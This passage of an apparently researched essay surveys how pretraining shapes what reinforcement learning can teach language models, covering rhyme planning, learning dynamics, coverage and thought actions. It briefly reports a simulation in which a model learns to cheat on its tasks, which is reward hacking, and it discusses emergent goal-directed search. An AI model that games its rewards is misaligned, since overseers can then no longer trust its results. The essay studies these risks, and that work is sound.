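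Later work narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyzed a transformer with a single simplified layer and found a condition on the data under which training produces such an optimizer. Without that condition, the trained network generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent. When an optimizer does emerge, it recovers the true distribution only under a further condition. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues adds that linear regression of this kind is not agentic behavior. This seems right, although the network may still be optimizing in the literal sense of searching for the rule that best fits a sequence. It would not use that rule after the sequence ends.

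### Planning a rhyme

Poetry offers a better test of planning, because a rhyme has to come at the end of a line and the words before it have to lead there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model ended the second line with "rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model's activations already had a component that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that component, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and also changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted a component for "green", the line could end with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

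Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining, so this experiment cannot show what prediction builds alone. Maar and colleagues come closer, because the 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, included versions that had only been pretrained. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. This shifted the second line toward the other rhyme. For example, one model ended the second line with "bathed in a golden light" instead of a phrase about joy that "will sing".

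To test whether the second line of a rhyming couplet prepares for its last word, researchers deleted that word and the whole first line, then had each model fill in the last word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would explain. The effect was generally stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but it also appeared in models without that training. Training on prediction alone therefore produces some preparation for later words.

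How far ahead the models plan is less certain. In most of them, the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line, the word the second line must rhyme with. Changing the activations there may change the task rather than a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore examined the line break that follows. In the largest models of three families, a probe could extract the coming rhyme from the activations there. But when they replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B reliably switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote and did not use the information at the line break.

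Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test, counting something as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the planned word and to prepare the context for it. In sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because "accountant" will follow. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Features representing the planned word were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

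In couplets, steering the larger Qwen models toward a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words the models wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. The models usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme near its end. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, but both may reflect plans that reach only a few words ahead. A phrase like "in the night" prepares for its last word and could help a model restore the rhyme, even if the rest of the line does nothing to set it up. Hanna and Ameisen found a few such local plans, and in the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the rhyme mainly influenced words toward the end of the line. Most of Hanna and Ameisen's evidence comes from instruction-trained models, so it probably doesn't understate what prediction alone achieves at that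 size.

Ordinary text seems to require even less planning. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a possible reason, which is that during pretraining the model always receives the real text up to the current position. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the next input contains "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own words, so a failure to plan can spoil the rest of the attempt. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the Sokoban network, which had to continue from the position each bad push created.

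### What the planning is for

The Sokoban network and the rhyming models both represent something that comes later and choose earlier steps to suit it. In Sokoban, training scored the network on the state of the board. The network's weights encode the objective, which is the same in every level. In the 2024 study, once researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The rhyming model just wrote "green", but a couplet gives it little room to recover, so the comparison is only suggestive.

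In pretraining, anticipating a word is useful only because it improves predictions. The writer had "accountant" in mind when writing "an", so a model that can anticipate "accountant" predicts "an" better. This is a small, measurable case of the human-modeling argument. But preferring one ending to another doesn't improve the model's score, because its predictions can't change the text it is scored on. Its target word depends on the text, so changing a poem's first line changes the rhyme it anticipates.

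Such a target can still last a long time. If a text follows a character with a goal, an accurate continuation has to keep to that goal throughout, and a model connected to tools could pursue it with real consequences. But a different text would bring a different goal, and nothing in pretraining favors keeping the first. Training can start to favor one outcome across many different texts only when it scores the effects of what the model writes.

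## How the starting probability of a strategy sets the reward it needs

The outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on whether the pretrained model already plans its way through a task once in a thousand attempts or only once in a billion. In a simple model of the policy gradient, the reward a strategy needs rises steeply as its starting probability falls. Several experiments from 2026 have deliberately varied that probability.

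### Two strategies and a softmax

Suppose that a model can approach a task in two ways, by search or by habit. It has an adjustable number, or logit, for each: $z_1$ for search and $z_2$ for habit. A softmax turns these into probabilities, so that the model searches with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

and otherwise follows habit. Habit earns an average reward of $r$, and search earns $r + D$, so the expected reward is $r + pD$. A small increase in $z_1$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and the same increase in $z_2$ lowers it by that amount. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, therefore raises $z_1$ at the rate $p(1-p)D$ and lowers $z_2$ at the same rate. The log-odds of search are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_1 - z_2$, which gives

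$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)D$$

Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The research group Geodesic, which has simulated the same kind of model with three strategies, explains that the update to each strategy's logit is how much better the strategy is than the current average, multiplied by how likely the model is to sample it. The probability of a rare strategy can therefore hardly grow even when the strategy is far better than average.

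While $p$ is small, the equation reduces to $dp/dt \approx 2Dp^2$. Its solution is $1/p = 1/p_0 - 2Dt$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability, so search becomes the more likely strategy after about $1/(2Dp_0)$ units of time. With $D = 1$ and $p_0$ at one in a thousand, that is 500 units. The probability of search stays low for nearly all of that time, reaching only 0.2% after 250 units and 1% after 450. Under the exact equation, it reaches 50% after 506 units and 90% about seven units later.

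A different update rule is much kinder to rare strategies. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits, leads to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)D$$

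The strategy's log-odds now grow at the constant rate $D$, however rare the strategy is, so it takes over after a time of about $\ln(1/p_0)/D$. With $D = 1$, the two rules compare as follows.

| | Starting probability of one in a billion | Starting probability of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, softmax gradient | 500 million | 500 |
| Takeover time, replicator equation | 20.7 | 6.9 |
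| Expected appearances in a million rollouts | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If pretraining raises the starting probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the takeover is a million times faster under the first rule but only three times faster under the second.

Pretraining can make search more probable, but it can also improve habit, which shrinks search's margin $D$. If habit earns 0.8 out of 1 and search earns 1, then $D$ is 0.2, and the 500 units become 2,500. If pretraining makes search 1,000 times more probable but cuts the margin to a tenth of its previous size, search still becomes dominant 100 times sooner under the softmax gradient, but later than before under the replicator equation.

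A strategy that earns less reward can still win for a while if it starts with a higher probability. Geodesic simulated a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly or cheat on all of them. When both strategies were equally likely at the start, the model learned to cheat. When cheating started out rare, the model learned the honest solution first and drifted toward cheating only after much more training. By the same logic, a model could settle into a good habit long before it discovers a search that works slightly better. Starting probabilities matter even more when two strategies earn exactly the same reward, which is important for competing motives.

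### What a limited number of rollouts adds

Both equations use the average update, which includes every strategy in proportion to its probability. Actual training uses only the rollouts it samples. In a million rollouts, a strategy with a probability of one in a thousand appears about 1,000 times, while one with a probability of one in a billion has a 99.9% chance of never appearing.

The replicator equation's short time of 20.7 units is therefore misleading. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the equation as the limit of a learning rule whose steps become very small, and cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin on Cross learning. In Cross learning, a rewarded action's probability moves a fraction of the way toward 1. If the fraction is 0.01, one rewarded appearance raises a strategy's probability from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Rare strategies grow quickly on average because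 each success raises their probability so much, but the first success takes an average of $1/p_0$ rollouts under any rule that learns only from its own samples.

Language-model training matches neither equation exactly. A network doesn't have a separate logit for each strategy, and common optimizers such as Adam rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how the reward a strategy needs depends on its starting probability.

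### Counting successes before training begins

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they could set a strategy's starting probability through the pretraining data. A player has to clear obstacles, such as a locked chest, and has two tools for each. The usual tool, here a key, works 80% of the time if the lock is unchanged. But in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, such as a hammer, does. After the key fails once, there is a 21% chance that the lock has changed. After two failures the chance is 57%, which makes the hammer the better bet.

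The researchers trained small language models from scratch, most with 10.7 million weights, on 9 million games by a simulated player. They varied how often this player switched tools in time, so that the share of decisions after two failures that were switches ranged from 1 in 23 down to 1 in 23,000. They then rewarded the models for leaving the room within a step limit, using GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group.

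Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the nine tested rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the pretraining games, none of the 90 runs learned it. Training instead lowered the switch's small starting probability by between a quarter and a half. This cannot happen in the two-strategy model, where the better strategy always gains probability. In a network, rewarding use of the key where it works probably also makes the network more likely to use it where it doesn't.

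Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from a number they computed before reinforcement learning began. Let $q_i$ be the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ switches at the right time and wins, $N$ the number of attempts in a group, and $m$ the number of times each problem appears. The expected number of groups with at least one such win is

$$G = \sum_i m\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

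Across 400 runs, a run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was 10% at about 10 expected groups and 90% at about 80.

Large groups did badly because their runs included too few problems with a changed lock. With 102,400 attempts divided into groups of 256, a run covers 400 problems, and only about 20 can be expected to have a changed lock. Such a run is unlikely to reach 35 successful groups however often it finds the hammer, and only one in ten runs learned to switch. With groups of 4 or 16 and the same number of attempts, nine in ten did. When the 400 problems were shown eight times each, ten out of ten runs with the larger groups learned to switch.

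More training also made up for a lower starting probability. With four or eight times the usual number of attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. Based on the same count, a run would need about 40 times the usual number of attempts to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer. The reward needed therefore rises roughly in proportion to $1/p_0$, as it does under the softmax gradient, and much faster than the logarithmic growth in the replicator formula.

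Training continuously raised the success rate. With one long run per seed, nine of ten seeds succeeded. When the researchers split that run into two, four or eight shorter ones, each starting again from the base model, the number of seeds in which any run succeeded fell to seven, five and three respectively. Each restart discarded the small gains that would have made the next success more likely.

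These results come from a synthetic world and models with at most 85 million weights, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do not expect the figure of 35 to hold elsewhere. A lower learning rate, or plain gradient descent instead of the Adam variant they normally used, raised the requirement two- to threefold. In all thirteen training recipes, though, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems.

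In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned the general strategy of trying the other tool, and successes on any rule contributed to it. If search behaves similarly, its chances of being learned depend on how often it succeeds across all the training tasks, so a strategy too rare to learn from any one task might still be learnable from thousands together.

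### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the starting probability of a line from a film in existing language models. They trained one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only if the output contained the whole line. The percentages below come from 10,000 samples per model.

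| Model | Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Raised | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
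| All four | Lowered | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Every model that started above 3% learned the line almost perfectly, and every model that started below 0.5% mostly or entirely failed. The largest model failed without help, because it never produced the line. The unmodified Qwen2-7B plateaued for about 40 steps and then rose quickly to near-perfect performance, roughly as the two-strategy model predicts.

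A second experiment used one problem from a mathematics competition, which asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training with a sparse reward and 10.2% after. A copy that had first learned the answer started at 26.6% and reached 85.9%. In the film quotation experiment, however, a starting rate of 3.5% was enough for near-perfect success, so starting probability alone does not determine the outcome. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and may also have differed in the number of useful groups.

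Clay and colleagues also tried dense rewards, which give credit for partial success. For the mathematics problem, another language model checked for five intermediate steps and gave more reward for the later ones. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%. Dense rewards help because the model can learn one step at a time. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It then completes all five only once in 100,000 attempts. If each step earns a reward, training can strengthen the steps one after another, and the next step to be learned always has a one-in-ten chance of success.

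They conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior with almost no initial probability, but their results support a weaker claim. The dense reward worked well for models that started at 0.48% and 3.9%, but it failed for every model that started at zero. On the mathematics problem, the model that had learned to avoid the answer earned much of the partial credit but never got the answer right. Deliberately suppressed behavior may be harder to teach than behavior that is merely rare.

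### Coverage

The probability that a base model gives to good answers is its *coverage*. For a prompt $x$ and a base model $\pi_0$, it can be written as

$$C(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{good}} \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over all good responses $y$. The chance of finding at least one in $k$ samples is $1-(1-C)^k$, which is what pass@k estimates. With coverage of 1%, a single sample succeeds 1% of the time, but 100 samples contain a success 63% of the time. According to the coverage principle, which Clay and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, pretraining prepares a model for later training mainly by giving good responses enough probability. How well a model predicts text on average can be a poor guide to this, since an average may hardly reflect how much probability the model gives to a few rare but excellent responses.

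A model can have all the skills a solution requires and still have almost no coverage. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the digits one place to the left and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. When asked to carry out two to four operations in a row, they solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions then did not help the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma-3-1B's success rate to 48%.

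Gemma did have some coverage before reinforcement learning. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which means at least six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. The test could easily have missed this, because zero successes in 9,600 attempts only makes an average success rate above about 0.03% unlikely, and Gemma's could have been several times lower.

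A little instruction made a large difference for the others. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, and the same reinforcement learning raised that to 45%. This matters for whether pretraining makes search easy to learn, because a language model may predict consequences and judge outcomes well without ever combining the two in a rollout. Reward would then have no search to strengthen. But a small amount of text that shows the combination can be enough to produce some search for reward to strengthen.

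Coverage of correct answers also differs from coverage of search, because pass@k includes answers the model reaches by habit, recall or luck. High coverage can therefore mean that search has little left to add. To search in written reasoning, the model must also start thinking, and the probability of such thought actions needs separate analysis.

### How much reward developers apply

Patel and Kourabi's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) reported that developers generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, but that has since changed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models entirely to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*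 (February 2026) reported that Scale AI, a data supplier to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was by then working mostly on reinforcement learning.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, disclosed that it used more computing power to train its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model. Digital Applied, a vendor, knows of no other developer that has stated this plainly. In November 2026, Lambert compared the resources now needed for complete post-training at the frontier with the situation of pretraining in early 2023, when it was moving out of reach for most researchers (*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

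There are few figures on how much reinforcement learning the largest developers use. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, but it doesn't give the share used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Compute figures alone may therefore understate how much training a model now receives.

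Small-scale research gives some idea of what share of computing power should go to reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. With small budgets, improving the starting point first worked better. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that better pretraining raises the best share for reinforcement learning within the budget for later training. In its model, however, pretraining always receives the most computing power, and the best share for reinforcement learning eventually falls again as the total budget grows.

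So "a little reward" no longer describes well how much effort leading developers put into reinforcement learning, though the rewards may still carry little information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model like o3 generates over a million tokens when it attempts a task near the limit of its abilities. If the reward is just pass or fail, training gets less than one bit of information per million tokens. A trillion tokens would be enough for at most a million such attempts.

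Whether that is enough depends on the strategy's starting probability. As an illustration, suppose the threshold of 35 successful groups applied here, with 16 attempts per group and a million tokens per attempt. A search that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about 35,000 attempts, or 35 billion tokens. A search that succeeds once in a billion would need about 35 billion attempts, or 35 quadrillion tokens. Heavy reinforcement learning can reach rarer strategies, but a one-in-a-million strategy takes a thousand times as many attempts as a one-in-a-thousand strategy, unless partial rewards or demonstrations reduce the number needed.

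## When reward selects thinking before acting

To search in written reasoning, a model has to write before it answers, although the writing itself earns no reward. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) conclude that reinforcement learning selects such steps only if the policy already acts better after thinking than before it. Pretraining can produce a policy that meets this condition, whereas a network with random weights would meet it only by chance.

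### Actions that change only the agent's thoughts

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps from now is worth 0.81.

Hanna and Corrado add a thought state $\tau$ and a set of thought actions. A thought action changes $\tau$ but does not affect the world or earn reward. At each step, the policy receives the world state $s$ and the thought state, then chooses either a thought action or an action in the world. A thought action takes up a step, so it delays every later reward.

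The thought state matters only because the policy takes it as input. An agent with two thought states has a sub-policy for each, and a thought action switches between them. Hanna and Corrado assume that a given thought action in a given situation always leads to the same thought state, and that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. They also rule out negative rewards, because otherwise an agent could keep thinking just to delay a loss.

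In a language model, the thought state is the text written so far that doesn't affect the grade. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes its reasoning between two markers, and the program that checks its answers ignores everything between them. Each reasoning token is a thought action, and each answer token is an action in the world.

### Why training can favor a step that an optimal policy skips

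Hanna and Corrado first prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action (Proposition 4). If a policy thinks $k$ times and then acts, another policy could take the same action immediately and collect the same rewards $k$ steps sooner, so the first policy is not optimal.

A policy in training is not optimal yet, and for such a policy thinking can pay. Theorem 5 concerns policy iteration, an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Policy iteration calculates the value $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ of every situation, which is the discounted reward that the current policy $\pi$ would collect from there. In each situation it then switches to the action with the highest value, on the assumption that the old policy takes over afterwards. A thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. To win, it has to beat every action in the world, including the one the policy would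 take now, so policy improvement selects it only if

$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

The new thought state must therefore have a higher value than the old one under the existing policy, but this is not sufficient. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.30 from its current thought state and 0.50 from another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, switching is worth 0.45, which is more than 0.30. But if some other action in the world is worth 0.47, policy improvement selects that action instead of thinking.

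Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right end. At first, the agent always walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of policy improvement, an agent in the bad thought state switches to the good one and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal, because walking right immediately saves a step. After ten rounds, it walks right from every position without thinking first. Thinking let the agent use a skill it already had until training taught it to walk right directly.

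The value of a thought state depends on what the existing policy would do next, including any further thinking. The opening words of a search are therefore worth writing only if the policy tends to continue the search and then act on the result. A pretrained model usually continues a text the way it began, so one sentence of planning can make the rest of the plan likely. Hanna and Corrado also show that if policy improvement selects two thoughts in a row, the second leads to a better thought state than the first. Thinking ends when another thought would add less value than the delay would take away.

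The corridor suggests that thinking eventually gives way to an amortized policy, but there are two reasons to doubt this for language models. If training applies no discount and no length penalty, thinking doesn't reduce reward, so a policy can keep thinking before it acts and still be optimal. The proof also assumes that the policy can map every situation to the right action. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps per token, so it may be unable to give some answers without first writing out its reasoning. Hanna and Corrado suggest that limited capacity might make thinking more useful, but leave the question open.

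Reward doesn't always favor thinking, even in the short run. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Li (2025) let models that process images and text choose during reinforcement learning whether to think. Each model settled on thinking or not thinking, depending on its capability, and did at least as well as when training forced it to do one or the other. This fits Theorem 5 if thinking led to better answers in some models but not others.

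### When a thought makes success easier to find

Policy iteration knows the value of every option, but actual training has to discover good strategies by sampling. Proposition 7 deals with this for tasks that pay 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Let $p_0$ be a lower limit on the chance of reaching the goal without the thought, $p_1$ the same limit after it, and $p_c$ the lowest chance that the policy has the thought at all. Thinking makes exploration easier, in a sense explained below, if

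$$p_c \cdot p_1 > p_0$$

The product on the left is, in effect, the starting probability of the whole strategy. Suppose a model begins a plan in 2% of attempts, and succeeds in 10% of attempts with a plan but only 0.01% of those without one. The probability of planning and then succeeding is 0.2%, which is 20 times the success rate without a plan. If the reward needed to strengthen a strategy is inversely proportional to its starting probability, as in the puzzle-world experiments, strengthening the planning strategy would take about a twentieth as many attempts as strengthening the one without a plan.

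The proposition itself promises less. It concerns the effective horizon $H$, a measure of how hard exploration is, which earlier work had shown to satisfy

$$H \le 1 + \log_{|A|}\frac{\log 2T}{p}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ the length of an attempt and $p$ a lower limit on the chance of success. A larger $p$ lowers this upper bound, but the true difficulty may have been well below the bound to begin with. The result also requires a world without chance events.

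Pretraining can raise both factors, but if either is close to zero, improving the other hardly helps.

### Adding five numbers

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition of Theorem 5 by giving eleven of them 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. One version of each prompt ended at the equals sign, and the other continued with the partial sums. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the longer prompt ended with "20018 + 6850 =", which left a single addition.

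Every model did much better with the partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5.06% to 96.10% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 1.5% to 85.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 48.8% for Llama-2-7b. Even Tulu-2-7b, which had the lowest accuracy with partial sums, improved from 0.3% to 28.5%.

The thought state that contains the partial sums therefore has a much higher value under the existing policy, as Theorem 5 requires. But the researchers supplied the correct partial sums themselves, so the experiment measures something like $p_1$, the chance of success after the right thought. It does not measure $p_c$, the chance that a model would have that thought unprompted. Hanna and Corrado also did not train these models further with rewards, so they did not test the prediction that reward would select this kind of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models are better evidence that reward can do so.

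### A grid with three special actions

Hanna and Corrado did apply reinforcement learning in a second experiment, in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output A, B or C, none of which affects the grid. They pretrained a transformer to imitate a player that kept announcing A or B at random. This player took the shortest route to the lower right corner after A and to the upper left after B. The transformer sees the whole history of the attempt, including its own outputs, so it learned to move back and forth between the corners, following the last letter it had output.

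The reinforcement-learning task was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, a sequence the player had never treated as a single task. The only reward was 1 for completing both parts. Hanna and Corrado compared four agents. Two were pretrained and two started from random weights, and one of each pair could output the letters.

| | Letters allowed | Letters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Learned fastest | Learned, but much more slowly |
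| From random weights | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |

The fastest agent used thoughts in about 30% of its steps at the beginning and 15% at the end. The final share is about what two thoughts in a 14-step attempt would give, and a trained agent did output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. That agent had not reached the optimal policy of Proposition 4, which would walk the same route without outputting the letters.

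The researchers were surprised that the pretrained agent without letters learned at all. Ordinary moves could also trigger the skills. For example, after moving down two or three times in a row, the agent tended to keep heading for the lower right corner. Thoughts were just a more convenient trigger, because a single output was enough.

This is a clear but very small demonstration that pretraining combined with a sparse reward can produce what reward alone could not. The designers made sure that the pretrained agent had the two skills it needed and a one-letter command for each, so reinforcement learning only had to find a sequence of two commands.

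### Rewarding a controller inside the model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment without ready-made commands in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to find skills in a pretrained model's activations, then used reward to train a policy that chooses among those skills.

The agent has to step on colored squares in a fixed order, on a seven-by-seven grid with eight colors and four walls. Stepping on the wrong color ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence. In a harder version, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot and has to control its eight leg joints.

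Kobayashi and colleagues first pretrained a model to predict the actions of experts at this kind of task, without giving it the experts' goals or rewards. On the grid, each expert visited three pairs of colors. The later reinforcement-learning task consisted of six pairs, and none of the five transitions between them had occurred in the experts' tasks.

The pretrained model had learned to represent which goal an expert was currently pursuing. To find out whether this could steer behavior, the researchers trained one matrix $U$ for each goal and used it to change the activations $e$ in the middle of the network:

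$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Each matrix made the model head for one goal. When the researchers switched the matrices on in the right order, the model completed the new, longer tasks at a high rate, with its own weights unchanged.

They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce such matrices from short codes without rewards or the goal labels they had used until then. It received whole recordings of expert behavior, including what happened later, and learned to choose codes that helped the model predict the experts' actions more accurately. It also learned when to switch codes, and its switches coincided almost perfectly with when the experts changed goals.

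The researchers introduced reward only at this point. They froze the pretrained model and the parts of the metacontroller that turn codes into matrices and determine when to switch. They then used reward to train only a new policy, which chose the codes without access to future information. Each code stayed in effect until the next switch.

The pretrained model alone completed the new task in only about one in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Training with the controller reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot. Choosing skills helps because it makes random success more likely. If the codes corresponded perfectly to the four pairs of colors, six random choices would give the right sequence once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts, about 240 times as often as the pretrained model alone.

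The actual codes were less reliable. In the robot version, inserting a code for "go to blue" midway through an attempt raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a transition the experts had never made, inserting the right code raised success from 10% to 24%.

All the alternatives Kobayashi and colleagues tried failed within a million attempts. In one, the policy chose a new code at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start, but training couldn't use these successes to improve it, probably because it is hard to tell which of so many choices earned the reward. In another, the base model kept learning along with the metacontroller. The metacontroller then usually switched only once, at the beginning, and later reinforcement learning had almost no success. Pretraining evidently supplied skills that reinforcement learning could use, provided later training left them intact.

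It is less clear how much of this came from a world model. The base model learned both to imitate the experts' actions and to predict the agent's next observation, which is world modeling. On the grid, the controllers worked better on new tasks when training gave some weight to predicting observations, and with very little weight some models failed completely. The researchers suspect this failure is specific to their environment, so the failure is only weak evidence that the world model matters separately from imitation.

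### Small controllers in language models

Kobayashi and colleagues leave language models to future work. *INTACT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a frozen language model. An encoder first learns to replace written reasoning steps with a few vectors, and reinforcement learning then updates only the encoder.

There is more evidence on a simpler kind of controller, the steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such vectors while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as training all the weights did for nearly every combination of model and dataset, though a few fell noticeably short. The paper assumes that a steering vector can only amplify what the network already contains. If that is right,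 the results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brought out existing abilities.

*Label-free steering* (2026) extends the method to questions about images and audio, with a reward based on the majority vote among the model's own answers. The model gets no outside information about which answers are correct, so the improvement has to come from what it can already do. The method trained 100,000 parameters in a model with 7.6 billion, and did better on all six benchmarks than a standard method that trained about 50 times as many. Model size seems to help too, since Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the performance of full training.

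Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a single steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. The vector acted mainly on the first token of the answer, making "To" more likely. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

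In Hanna and Corrado's terms, the word "To" is a thought action. It adds nothing to the answer, but the existing policy does better after it. The word contains no plan or comparison of options. If one word can raise reward so much, a large improvement from a small amount of training is poor evidence that the training produced a search.

A model reasoning at length must choose which skill to use at many points. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether this choice is what reward teaches. They had a base model write the solution and, at each token, compared its next-token prediction with that of a version trained to reason. Where the predictions differed, a classifier used the trained model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result. A steering vector then pushed the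 base model toward that type of step.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this combination recovered an average of about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, while steering only 5 to 12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it recovered 11%. Choosing the type of step at random reduced the recovery to between 20 and 28% in the two models tested. Steering the base model in random directions made it perform worse than not steering it.

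Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. However, for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the combination fell short of its average on the two harder mathematics benchmarks, recovering only about 50 to 60% of the gap. The trained model also supplied the timing and the choice of steps throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing when to use each skill is simple.

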